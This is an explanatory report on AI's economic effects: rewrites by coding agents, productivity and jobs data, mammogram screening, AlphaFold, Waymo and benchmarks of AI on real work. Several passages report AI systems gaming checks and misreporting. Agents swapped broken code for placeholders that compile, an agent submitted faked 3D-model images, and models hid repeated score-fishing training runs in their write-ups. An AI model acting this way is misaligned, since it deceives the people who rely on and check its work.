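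App stores also leave out a lot of software. A bank that uses AI to improve its internal payment system adds no new app, and neither does a company that makes a popular app more reliable. Flat use of new apps is therefore compatible with gains elsewhere, but it is evidence against the idea that faster coding has already brought consumers many useful new products.

### Rewrites by one engineer and many agents

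The developers in the study adopted their tools by December 2025, and the models behind those tools have improved a lot since. Even within the study, the effect of Claude Code rose sharply after Anthropic released a better model in November 2025, so some of the limits may be temporary. Large rewrites are a good test of this, because for decades they were a standard example of work to avoid.

In a rewrite, engineers rebuild an existing program in a different programming language, usually to make it faster or more reliable. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* explains why these projects used to overrun. A team estimates nine months, but other engineers keep adding features to the old program, and the team has to copy those too, so the project can take two years.

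Bun is a program that runs code written in JavaScript, the main language of websites. Users download it more than 22 million times a month. It kept crashing or wasting memory because it was written in Zig, a language that leaves programmers to manage memory by hand. Rust rejects many such mistakes before the program can run. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Jarred Sumner (2026) describes how he used up to 64 copies of Claude at a time to move all 535,496 lines from Zig to Rust in 11 days in May 2026.

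Sumner first spent about three hours working out with Claude how to translate each common pattern, and tried the method on 3 of the 1,448 files. Then, for each file, one copy of Claude wrote the translation, two others looked for faults, and another made the corrections. The first full attempt to compile the code into a program that a computer can run produced about 16,000 errors. The agents worked through these errors, then through Bun's tests. In two days the number of failing test files fell from 972 to 23, and a few days later every test passed.

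Sumner spent most of his time watching for problems in the process. At one point, when parts of the program wouldn't compile, the agents replaced them with empty placeholders that would. He changed the agents' instructions so that the reviewers would reject such tricks. He did not repair the code by hand.

The computing cost about $165,000 at list prices. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the program well would have needed about a year. He works for Anthropic, which sells Claude, and nobody has tested his estimate. But the new program works, and Anthropic has used it in Claude Code since June. Simon Willison, a programmer with a well-known blog, found its Rust files in his copy of Claude Code.

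*Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* (Toub, 2026) describes how GitHub did something similar with the software that runs its Copilot agents, producing more than 800,000 lines of Rust in about 14 and a half weeks. According to *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026), Stephen Toub, who led the work, estimated that it took about $120,000 in computing and three weeks of his own time, and thought a whole team would once have needed a year or two.

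GitHub advertised this as the work of "just one engineer and a team of agents". In *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration*, Jovanović (2026) says this is true only in a narrow sense, because Toub's colleagues reviewed the work and built the parts that connect it to other programs. InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026) reports 128 separate pull requests, with human review. Nobody read all 800,000 lines. Human review was the slow step in the GitHub study, but both teams here did much less of it per line of code.

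### Why a rewrite is easier to check than a new product

Both teams could do this because they already had a working program to copy. Engineer's Codex points out that the old program serves as the specification, which describes what the new one must do. If the old version of Bun turns a certain input into a certain output, the new one should do the same, and a computer can check that without human judgment. Bun's tests make more than a million such checks. The team had written them in a different language from the program, so they worked on the new version unchanged.

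In the 100-hour project, most of the 70 hours outside coding were spent deciding what to build and finding out whether it worked. A team rewriting a program did much of that work years ago, when it built the original. A rewrite that takes 11 days also avoids the old cause of delay, because other engineers can't add many features to the original in that time.

The method's reliability depends on its checks. Sumner counts 19 faults that the rewrite introduced, all of which his team has fixed. In one, the code looked identical in both languages, but an essential step sat inside a kind of check that Rust removes from the finished version of a program, so the test version worked but the finished one didn't. Engineer's Codex warns that agents miss an old system's undocumented behaviour.

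That is a bigger problem for the old systems that governments and banks depend on. *Migrating Legacy Like a North Star Engineer*, a blog post about Microsoft's goal of having one engineer rewrite a million lines in a month, calls it "dangerously naive" to expect a few engineers with AI to modernise programs of several million lines in months. Sumner's pace was faster than Microsoft's goal, but Bun had its original author in charge and an unusually thorough set of tests, and a forty-year-old benefits system may have neither.

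A new product has no old version to compare it with. A test can confirm that a button saves a document, but not that customers want the button or that the product should exist. Teams mostly find that out by building something, watching people use it and changing it, and watching people takes time however fast the team builds. Faster coding does help, because a team can try more ideas. Engineer's Codex reports that a week of experiments on ideas previously not worth the effort improved an AI agent that already had few easy improvements left.

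AI therefore seems to be easing some of the limits in the GitHub study more than others. Writing code and checking it against a clear standard are quickly becoming easier, and the 30% rise in releases is probably smaller than the rise that tools from late 2026 would produce. The rewrites don't show that AI has sped up deciding what to make or finding people who will use it.

Bun also shows that the early steps can be a misleading measure of output. The rewrite added more than a million lines of code in 6,778 commits but produced no new product. Users got a program that does the same things 2% to 5% faster, wastes less memory and has at least 128 fewer bugs. Sumner writes that when Claude Code switched to it, "barely anyone noticed". By Sumner's account, the realistic alternative was to keep fixing the old program's bugs one at a time, so the project did not save three engineers a year of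 work.

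## Firms, jobs and national productivity figures

A faster worker raises a firm's productivity only if the firm sells more or pays for fewer hours. Company accounts record sales, staff and wages, so economists can use them to look for these gains without relying on workers' estimates of the time they save.

### Firms that adopted AI

*AI adoption, productivity and employment* (Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues, 2026) covers more than 12,000 European and American firms between 2019 and 2024. It links the firms' financial statements to a survey in which managers said whether they used "big data analytics and artificial intelligence" in at least part of the business. The question covers sales forecasting and automated form-filling as well as chatbots, and many of the answers predate ChatGPT.

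European firms that used AI sold about 16% more per employee than non-users of the same size, age, country and industry. Most of that gap has other causes, since the users also had more assets and invested more. Adjusting for assets, investment, profits and debt reduces the gap to under 3%.

Firms choose whether to adopt AI, so even the smaller gap could be misleading. A gifted manager, for example, might lead her firm both to adopt AI and to sell more. The economists therefore replaced each European firm's own choice with a prediction based on American firms, which its manager does not influence. For each European firm, they found the five most similar American firms in the same industry and size class, matching on investment per employee, whether the firm had issued shares or bonds, whether it developed new products or methods, and whether it formally monitored its own performance. If at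 least three of the five used AI, they counted the European firm as an adopter, whether or not it actually was.

On this measure, AI raised sales per employee by 4%. The estimate for value added, which is sales minus the goods and services the firm bought, is 3.4% and less certain. Both figures are one-off differences in level, not annual growth rates.

Within an industry and size class, the prediction comes entirely from the matching traits. A firm that innovates and watches its performance closely would probably sell more per employee even without AI. The final comparison does not hold those two traits constant, so part of the 4% may come from good management rather than AI.

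Predicted adopters employed 1.2% fewer people, a difference indistinguishable from zero, and paid 3.3% more per employee. Aldasoro and colleagues conclude that AI gave employees better tools and did not replace them, at least in the short run. The productivity gains came in larger firms, at 4% in those with 50 to 249 employees and 8% in those with 250 or more. Estimates for smaller firms were negative but very imprecise. Preparing data and retraining staff cost a lot up front, and a large firm can spread that cost over more work. AI was also associated with bigger gains in firms that invested more in software, data and, above all, training.

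More recent evidence is less reassuring about jobs. In *Corporate AI Adoption and Firm-level Outcomes*, Rice and Guerrini (2026) followed 13,331 listed companies worldwide up to the end of 2025. They used a language model to search transcripts of earnings calls, in which managers discuss results with investors, for signs that a company was deploying AI. They then matched 1,296 adopters with similar companies that had not adopted AI.

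Before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, revenue per employee grew about 1.4 percentage points a year more slowly at adopters than at matched firms, while employment growth did not clearly differ. Since then, adopters' employment has grown 0.7 points a year more slowly and their revenue per employee about 1.6 points faster, although the revenue result is only marginally significant. Companies may have first paid to reorganise around AI and may now be starting to do the same work with fewer people.

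However, executives who already plan to cut jobs have a reason to talk about AI on these calls, and matching companies on past results does not correct for this. *Fed study* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that researchers at the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis searched 490,000 earnings calls and found a surge in AI productivity only in what managers said. *AI, Productivity, and Work* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) reports similar results from a survey of American executives. Most firms had adopted AI but used it little, and measured gains lagged behind those executives perceived.

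### Danish workers' pay and hours

Company accounts don't distinguish employees who use AI from those who don't. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, compared the two groups in Denmark, where the statistics office can link survey answers to official monthly records of everyone's pay and hours. In late 2024 they surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in 11 occupations that chatbots seemed likely to affect, including accounting, software development and teaching. They then compared how earnings had changed since ChatGPT's release for chatbot users and similar non-users.

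The latest revision, from March 2026, estimates that the effects on earnings and hours are about zero and rules out average effects larger than 2%. Neither daily users nor people who said they saved over an hour a day earned more than they otherwise would have. Hiring, employment and total wages changed no differently at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use than at those that didn't.

Most users (85%) put the time they saved into other tasks. Some of those tasks existed only because of AI. A teacher who saves an hour preparing lessons might spend it checking whether pupils wrote their own homework. About 8% of users whose employer had not promoted chatbots took on new AI-related tasks, compared with about 17% of those whose employer had. Users were also more likely to have changed occupation, and the earnings of those who switched grew 12 percentage points faster than other workers', but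 there were too few to raise the average.

These results are weak evidence about output, because earnings and hours would not change if users did 5% more work and their employers kept the proceeds. Humlum and Vestergaard had company accounts only up to 2022. Their pay records end in December 2024, so they cover the use of chatbots but not the later spread of coding agents.

### What the national figures show

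The U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) measures productivity as output per hour in the nonfarm business sector, which excludes farms and government. According to BLS's *Productivity and Costs* (2026), productivity rose 2.4% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, as output grew 2.6% and hours 0.2%. The bureau's first estimate, in *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent from third quarter 2025*, was slightly lower. Growth figures for single quarters are much noisier. The bureau first put third-quarter growth at an annual rate of 3.6% and raised it to 4.9% a month later.

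Longer periods are more informative. American productivity has grown 2.3% a year since the end of 2019, compared with 1.5% a year from 2007 to 2019 and 2.2% since 1947. Growth has therefore returned to roughly its post-war average, and it sped up three years before ChatGPT was released.

Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), staff at the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, reviewed the evidence in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*. They conclude that AI's effect on national productivity has been small so far and that the recent pickup in productivity growth probably has earlier causes. *America's Productivity Is Growing At Its Fastest Pace In Decades* (International Business Times, 2026) describes Federal Reserve research that attributes much of the recent improvement to more investment and heavier use of equipment and labour. A factory that runs its machines longer and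 keeps its staff busier produces more per hour, even if nobody has found a better method.

The Federal Reserve economists expect AI to have large and lasting effects on productivity in the long run, as does James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank. In *What the Federal Reserve Is Saying About the State of the AI*, Pethokoukis (2026) was not surprised by the conclusion that AI has played little part in the upturn, and he thinks businesses will be eager to announce the gains once they arrive.

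The clearest sign of faster growth is in the information sector, which includes publishing, broadcasting, telecommunications and data centres. Output per worker there rose 13.7% in the year to the second quarter of 2026, compared with 2.2% in the whole economy, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector* (2026). The sector had already averaged 7.7% a year since 2010, so only about six points of the rise are unusual. It employs 1.8% of workers. If it produces 5% of national output, those six points add roughly 0.3 points to national growth. This extra growth may not come from better use of AI, because a data centre that doubles its servers sells far more computing with about the same number of staff.

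There are hints of a wider effect. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, compared American industries and found that productivity grew about 2.9 points more from 2022 to 2025, relative to earlier trends, where the share of workers using AI was 10 percentage points higher. European industries followed a similar pattern, which was absent between 2015 and 2019. AI cannot explain the whole difference, because about 43% of American workers use it at work, so the estimate would imply some 12 points of extra growth across the economy. At its recent pace, productivity grows only about 7% in three years. Bick and colleagues do not claim that AI caused the faster growth, and fast-growing industries may have adopted AI sooner.

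### Spending on AI and using it

AI can raise a country's output well before it makes anybody more productive. Gross domestic product (GDP), the usual measure of national output, includes investment and subtracts imports. If a company spends $10 billion on an American data centre, with $4 billion going to local construction and $6 billion to imported chips, US GDP rises by $4 billion even if nobody ever uses the data centre. Labour productivity need not change much, because the builders' hours rise along with the output.

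AI use yields more output from the same hours. The fees firms pay AI companies are not an additional gain. If a translation bureau pays a monthly fee for AI software but translates no more documents than before, statisticians add the fee to the software supplier's contribution to GDP and deduct it from the bureau's, so the total stays the same.

Over time the two effects partly overlap, since data centres become part of the country's stock of equipment. Rearranging the formula for TFP from the first section gives

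labour productivity growth = capital share × growth in capital per hour worked + TFP growth

With a capital share of 40%, a 3% rise in capital per hour worked adds 1.2 percentage points to labour productivity growth. Fast growth in output per hour could therefore reflect a construction boom, so total factor productivity (TFP) is the better measure for detecting gains from using AI. But TFP also rises when firms work their existing machines harder, unless economists correct for it.

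In July 2026, economists at the Federal Reserve proposed indicators for telling when AI's effects spread from investment to productivity and jobs. They noted that share prices had reacted strongly to news about AI, while output and employment showed few signs of a broad transformation. Carollo and colleagues found that the investment boom has clearly affected prices, such as those of memory chips, and has raised overall inflation.

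### Jobs, especially first jobs

*Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) is the study that tracks American jobs most closely. It uses records from the payroll company ADP on 3.5 to 5 million employees a month, up to June 2026. It ranks occupations by how many of their tasks a language model could help with or take over, and splits them into five groups from least to most exposed.

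| Group of workers | Change in employment, November 2022 to June 2026 |
|---|---|
| Everyone in the sample | +6% |
| Most exposed fifth of occupations, all ages | +4% |
| Ages 22–25, three least exposed fifths | +10% |
| Ages 22–25, two most exposed fifths | −11% |
| Ages 35–49, two most exposed fifths | about +10% |

The table shows no sign of mass displacement, but employment has fallen among young workers in exposed occupations. For every 100 of them employed in November 2022, 89 were employed in June 2026. If their employment had grown at the same rate as that of their less exposed peers, the number would have been 110. The shortfall is 19%, up from 15% a year earlier.

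Employers have mostly reduced hiring rather than laid people off. Young workers in occupations exposed to AI left or lost their jobs less often than before, but firms hired fewer new ones. If a company cuts its yearly graduate hiring from twenty to twelve, nobody is made redundant, so the change doesn't appear in layoff figures.

Employment fell mainly in occupations where people hand whole tasks over to AI, and was flat or rising where they mostly work with it. The assistant in the customer-support experiment made novices more valuable, but a system that does a novice's work on its own removes the reason to hire one. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also suggest that AI can easily reproduce what people learn from textbooks, while experienced workers know things that nobody has written down.

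The economists themselves list several good reasons to doubt that AI explains the whole gap. When they compared the most and least exposed occupations directly, the gap for young workers was 18 points. Among occupations with similar shares of graduates it was about 9 points, and after they also allowed for interest rates and remote work it was 8 points and no longer clearly different from zero. The market for young graduates may have weakened for other reasons. But graduates do much of the work that AI does well, so comparing occupations with similar shares of graduates may also remove part of AI's effect.

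Some of the divergence between occupations began before ChatGPT, particularly during the pandemic, but the young workers' relative position had returned to about its pre-pandemic level by November 2022 and has since dropped below it. The gap is also larger in ADP's data than in national surveys. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026) adds that, after improvements to its data, the estimates that adjust for each firm's overall hiring depend more on the method used.

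The Danish study by Humlum and Vestergaard found the same fall in early-career jobs in exposed occupations, but the fall was no larger at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use. If AI were the cause, the workplaces that adopted it should have cut back most. However, firms may be hiring less because they expect AI to do the work soon, whether or not they use it yet. Encouraging staff to use a chatbot is also very different from handing their work to an agent, and the Danish records end 18 months before the American ones. The American trend is consistent with AI reducing openings for beginners, but how much of the 19% it caused is unknown.

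The effect on national employment is still small. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the ADP sample, and their total employment fell only 2% because growth in jobs less exposed to AI nearly offset their losses in more exposed ones. Carollo and colleagues also see some effect on early-career workers and a few narrow occupations, and they think most of the transition is still to come.

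### Why workers' gains look smaller nationally

Much of the difference comes from how little most people use AI. Bick and colleagues asked workers in early 2026 how much time it had saved them in the previous week. American workers saved an average of 2.3% of their working time, counting those who didn't use AI. Since 43% of workers used it, the average user saved a little over 5%, or about two hours in a 40-hour week. In the European countries surveyed, where fewer people use AI, the average across all workers was between 1.0% and 1.8%. Most firms use AI lightly or not at all, according to Carollo and colleagues.

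If it all became output, even 2.3% would add about 0.7 points a year to productivity growth over the three years or so since ChatGPT's release. That is nearly the whole difference between the recent rate and the 2007 to 2019 rate. Since growth picked up before AI spread, much of the saved time has probably not become extra output. Workers may be overestimating the time they save, as the programmers in METR's study did, or spending it on checking AI's work and on tasks that add little to sales.

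Large gains in small occupations also add little to national productivity. If an occupation does 2% of a country's work and becomes 15% more productive, national productivity makes a one-time gain of 0.3%. Output per hour in American manufacturing fell 0.1% over the latest year, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics.

Firms also need time to reorganise. Among Danish workers whose employers encouraged chatbot use, supplied chatbots and offered training, 93% had tried them at work but only 28% used them daily. Many economists compare AI with early computing. In 1987 Robert Solow remarked, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics". Firms had to redesign their work around computers before the gains appeared. Aldasoro and colleagues found bigger effects from AI in firms that invested in training, which suggests that AI is similar.

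Reorganising a firm around AI distorts productivity statistics. If 5 of a firm's 100 employees spend a year building AI into its processes, the firm sells 5% less per hour worked, and statisticians record a fall in productivity even though the firm has built something of lasting value. Later the firm will sell more with no recorded investment to account for it, and productivity growth will look better than it is. Economists call this pattern the productivity J-curve, and Rice and Guerrini's results before and after ChatGPT roughly fit it.

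Statisticians may also miss improvements that reach customers. Software prices have risen, and Carollo and colleagues think this partly reflects added AI features. If a subscription costs 10% more because it now includes a useful assistant, and statisticians treat the whole increase as inflation, they record no extra output. The Bureau of Economic Analysis, which compiles American GDP, is examining how well its accounts capture AI, as its *Early Estimates of AI's Economic Impact* describes. Such errors could hide some gains, but they would have to be large to hide a broad boom, because fewer hours and higher sales would still show up in payrolls and company accounts.

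## AI built for one bounded problem and AI that can take over most human work

How much AI can raise output, and how many people it can replace, depends partly on the kind of AI that companies build. A bounded system is built for one defined problem, such as reading mammograms. A general system can take on many unrelated kinds of work without being rebuilt. For example, the same language model can draft letters, write software and answer questions about tax.

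Whether an AI system helps workers or replaces them depends on more than how many kinds of work it can do. A driverless taxi does only one job but needs no driver, while a translator who asks a general model for a better phrase still does the translating. A fuller description of a system also covers whether it plans its own steps and whether a person has to do something with the result before it is useful.

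| System | Kinds of work | Plans its own steps | Needs a person to use the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mammogram reader | One | No | Yes, a radiologist |
| Protein-shape predictor | One | No | Yes, a biologist |
| Driverless taxi | One | Yes, within a trip | No |
| General model as a chat assistant | Many | Very little | Yes |
| General model as an agent | Many | Yes | Less and less |

Even a narrow AI system can eliminate a job if it can do the work without a person. A system's breadth affects whether the displaced worker can find another job. A taxi driver who loses her job to a driverless car can look for work that machines can't do, but a broad enough system could do that work too.

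### Reading mammograms

Sweden regularly invites women aged 40 to 74 to breast screening, and two radiologists normally read each scan. Radiologists are scarce, so researchers at Lund University tested whether AI could safely take over some of the reading. Their trial, MASAI, randomly assigned 105,934 women to the usual procedure or to screening with AI between April 2021 and December 2022. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports the final results.

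In the AI group, a commercial program scored each scan from 1 to 10 for cancer risk and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist read the scans that scored 1 to 9 and two read those that scored 10, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*. About 90% of scans went to a single reader, according to the review *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*. That makes about 110 readings per 100 women instead of 200, a cut of about 45%, close to the 44% measured in the trial.

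The table combines the final results with the detection rates listed in another review, *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*.

| Result | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Cancers found in the two years after a clear scan, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of all these cancers that screening caught | 80.5% | 73.8% |
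| Share of women without cancer whom screening correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* has the subtitle "Fewer missed cancer cases", based on 82 missed cancers with AI and 93 without. The subtitle is a little too strong, because chance could easily produce a gap of 11 cases (p = 0.41). The researchers set out to show that AI would not raise the rate of missed cancers by more than 20%. They narrowly succeeded, because the rate with AI was 0.88 times the rate without it, and the upper end of the 95% confidence interval (0.65 to 1.18) was just below the limit of 1.20.

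With AI, screening found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but only about 0.2 fewer per 1,000 were diagnosed in the next two years. Most of the extra cancers therefore probably would not have caused symptoms in that time. Finding them early may save lives, but some might never have caused harm, and two years is too short to tell.

Results outside the trial are similar. Denmark's screening programme found 8.2 cancers per 1,000 scans with AI, up from 7.0, and cut radiologists' reading workload by 33.5%. In a German study of 463,094 women, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 5.7 without. Neither study randomised the women, so other differences between the groups may explain part of the gains.

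Swedish clinics cannot fill the saved hours with extra scans, because the number of scans depends on how many women the programme invites. The translation bureau faced the same limit with birth certificates. But radiologists do much more than screening, and Gommers told AJMC that the saved time could let them focus on other clinical tasks and might shorten waiting times.

The program may not always need a radiologist. In ScreenTrustCAD, another Swedish trial, AI alone found 0.98 times as many cancers as two radiologists (confidence interval 0.93 to 1.04). If regulators and patients accepted AI reading alone, a bounded system could take over the whole task without becoming any more general.

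### Predicting the shapes of proteins

A protein is a chain of smaller molecules, called amino acids, that folds into a particular shape. The shape largely determines what the protein does, so biologists want to know it when they design a drug or study a disease. Working out the shape in the laboratory, for example by growing a crystal of the protein and firing X-rays at it, can take months or years.

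AlphaFold, made by Google DeepMind, predicts a protein's shape from the order of its amino acids. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper et al., 2021) describes the method. The program looks up related proteins in other species and compares them. If two distant positions in the chain tend to change together during evolution, they probably touch in the folded protein, because a change in one would spoil the fit unless the other changed too. A neural network trained on the roughly 170,000 known structures uses many such hints to predict each atom's position. It also gives a confidence score for each part of the prediction.

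In a 2020 contest to predict protein structures that laboratories had solved but not yet published, AlphaFold's typical error in placing a protein's backbone was 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of a carbon atom. The next best method's typical error was 2.8 ångströms. DeepMind has since published predicted structures for more than 200 million proteins, roughly a thousand times as many as laboratories had solved.

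Nobody could predict these shapes reliably by hand, so AlphaFold took few people's jobs. Terwilliger and colleagues (2023) compared its predictions with laboratory data and concluded that they are useful hypotheses that speed up experiments but don't replace them. About a tenth of the parts with AlphaFold's highest confidence scores had substantial errors. DeepMind cites an analysis by the Innovation Growth Lab, a research group, in which scientists who used AlphaFold submitted over 40% more new laboratory structures. Busy laboratories may be quicker to adopt a new tool, so AlphaFold probably caused only part of that rise.

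Predicting protein structures suits a bounded system because each question has a right answer and laboratories had already solved many examples. Reading mammograms is similar, since biopsies and later diagnoses reveal which scans showed cancer. A company can use such records to train and check a program, but most office jobs leave no such record of right answers.

### A bounded system with no driver

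Waymo's driverless taxis can do far fewer kinds of task than a chatbot. They drive passengers around certain cities but can't load a suitcase or fix a tyre. But carrying passengers is most of a taxi driver's job, and Waymo gives more than half a million rides a week, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (November 2026). If a full-time driver completes 100 trips a week, that is the work of about 5,000 drivers. Waymo's own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles, up to June 2026, found that its taxis had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers.

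A bounded system can still meet situations its makers did not prepare it for. On 11 November 2026 California barred Waymo's cars from freeways after several had driven into a construction closure and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic. A human driver who had never seen such a roadblock would probably have understood it, because people bring general knowledge to a narrow job. Waymo paused its driverless freeway rides nationwide but kept running on city streets.

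### How long a task general systems can do alone

METR, which ran the trial of programmers, tracks general systems by the length of the tasks they can finish on their own. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays skilled professionals to do more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software, and records how long each takes. AI agents then attempt the same tasks. METR fits a curve relating an agent's chance of success to the time a person needs, and the agent's time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%. An agent with a two-hour horizon has a 50% chance of completing a task that takes a person two hours, although the agent usually finishes several times faster.

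Clark (2026), in *Import AI 455*, lists how the horizon of the best models has grown.

| Year | Model | Time horizon at 50% success |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | GPT-3.5 | about 30 seconds |
| 2023 | GPT-4 | 4 minutes |
| 2024 | o1 | 40 minutes |
| 2025 | GPT-5.2 | about 6 hours |
| Early 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours |

The latest figures are much less certain than the early ones. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives a range of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6, because METR had few tasks long enough to challenge it. By May 2026 METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

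The steps on this scale aren't equally hard either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people 2 minutes were almost as hard for AI as tasks taking 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold jumps.

METR explains why an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean that AI can do a person's eight-hour workday. The people it times are new to each task, like a freelancer on a first assignment, so an employee who knows the project would finish sooner. The tasks also come with clear instructions, and a computer can score most of them, while most jobs involve other people and results that no computer can score.

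Data from inside AI companies suggests a large gap between benchmark results and real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimates extrapolated from benchmarks with OpenAI's and Google's figures for their own employees' work. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated task lengths were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure for the same models and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam discusses the objection that some of the employees' tasks may have been impossible, which would make the models look worse than they are.

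In November 2026 METR researchers tried to measure more of this messy work, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues presented the updated results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the new tasks were longer and more open-ended, and models kept improving exponentially on the ones a computer can check. On one task that requires judgment, designing a new test for AI systems, METR's staff found none of the models' designs useful. Even so, they rated the newest models "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

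### Benchmarks made of paid work

The Remote Labor Index tests AI on jobs that somebody paid for. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and the data company Scale AI collected 240 projects from freelancers on the Upwork website, including 3D models, building designs, videos and data analysis. The median project took a person 11.5 hours. Human reviewers compare the AI's files with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work.

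In October 2025 the best AI agent produced acceptable work on 2.5% of the projects. By July 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had reached 16.1% and the next best model 8.3%, according to the Chinese technology outlet 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026). Part of Fable 5's lead may come from its budget of up to $150 a project, compared with $50 for the others. It attempted only 218 of the projects, but would have scored 14.6% even if it had failed all the rest. Newer models have probably raised the record.

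The testers also tried using AI to mark the work, which would have been far cheaper, but the AI reviewers overstated one model's success rate almost threefold. In one project, an agent submitted faked pictures of a 3D model, and a reviewer could spot the deception only by opening the model and inspecting its shape. A client who hands a project to an agent has to do the same kind of checking, which uses up some of the saving.

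Epoch AI, a research group, tested models on its own employees' work, such as planning a study or designing a chart. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two best models met 65% of the standards an employee would have to meet. None of the work was good enough to use without corrections. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on the length of other models' answers so low that 22% of the runs returned nothing, then presented this as a finding about those models. A follow-up, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), tested newer models, and none of them met the standard either.

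Epoch had dropped one task from the test because the AI had become good enough at it. Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable basic chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. Until a model is that good, somebody has to find and fix its mistakes, so a rise from 50% to 65% may save an employer little time. A smaller rise that makes the model good enough can remove the task from a person's job. The economic effects could therefore be sudden even if models improve steadily.

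#### Inventing a research method

Epoch's hardest test required new research. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 to invent a better way to train AI. Epoch compared the models' results with a recent method by human researchers, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. The models had never seen that method and could not search the internet. Each had 3,000 hours of computing on specialised chips.

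Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, mostly by adapting older techniques, and Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until one happened to score well, and their write-ups hid this or barely mentioned it. In its working notes, Fable 5 described the repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". A firm using such an agent would need an expert to check every result.

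Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, had probably seen the human method in training. Astra scored highest by partly rebuilding it, but still fell short. These models therefore struggled both to come up with an idea and to carry it out. This was a single task, and Owen and Bye add that progress has been exceptionally fast and that models from a year earlier would have done far worse.

### Who wants tools, and why

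Some economists and AI researchers think companies should focus on AI that extends what people can do. Erik Brynjolfsson, who worked on the customer-support and payroll studies, argues this in *The Turing Trap* (2022). The title refers to Alan Turing's proposal to test whether a machine can pass for a human in conversation. Brynjolfsson thinks this test gave researchers the wrong goal.

Brynjolfsson asks readers to imagine that Daedalus, the mythical Greek inventor, had built machines to do all the work of ancient Greece. Nobody would have had to herd sheep or make pots, but people would still have had no vaccines or aeroplanes. Most of the later rise in living standards came from doing things nobody could do before, so Brynjolfsson expects more value from AI that extends human abilities than from AI that copies them. AlphaFold fits this argument well. But the thought experiment assumes the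 machines can do only existing work. A general system that could do research might also invent vaccines, so the argument is stronger against copying today's tasks than against building general AI.

Brynjolfsson also argues that replacing workers weakens their bargaining power. Employers need workers to operate a tool, so workers can bargain for a share of what it produces. If a machine does the work alone, people come to depend on whoever owns it. This argument gets stronger as machines take over more of the work, whether or not they also invent new things.

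In *Building Pro-Worker Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Daron Acemoglu, David Autor and Simon Johnson judge a technology by whether it makes workers' expertise more valuable, and they favour technologies that create new tasks for people. For example, a tool that helps an electrician diagnose an unfamiliar fault would let her take on jobs she now has to turn down. By this standard the customer-support assistant is a mixed case, because it made novices more useful but made veterans' know-how less scarce.

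Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who runs the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, worries as much about losing control of AI as about jobs. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), he argues that companies should not build systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence, and that systems with one or two of these properties could still provide most of what people want from AI. He proposes legal limits on computing power, including a cap of 10²⁷ calculations for training a single model, and strict liability for developers when systems that combine all three cause harm.

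These proposals differ over driverless taxis. Aguirre's limits would allow them, because a car that can only drive isn't general, even if it replaced every taxi driver. Brynjolfsson and the three economists object to replacing workers, even with a narrow machine. Banning general systems therefore wouldn't be enough to protect jobs, and protecting taxi drivers wouldn't solve the problem of losing control of AI.

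### Replies to the case for tools

One reply is that most of AI's economic value depends on generality. In *Beyond AI Exposure*, Svanberg and colleagues (2024) studied bounded systems that inspect things by sight. In their example, a small bakery employs five bakers, each paid $48,000 a year, who spend about 6% of their time checking ingredients. Automating those checks would save roughly $14,000 a year, far too little to pay for building a system. They estimated that automation would be worthwhile for only 23% of the wages that American firms pay for visual tasks. A general model changes this calculation because its developer spreads the cost over millions of users, and the bakery pays only for what it uses.

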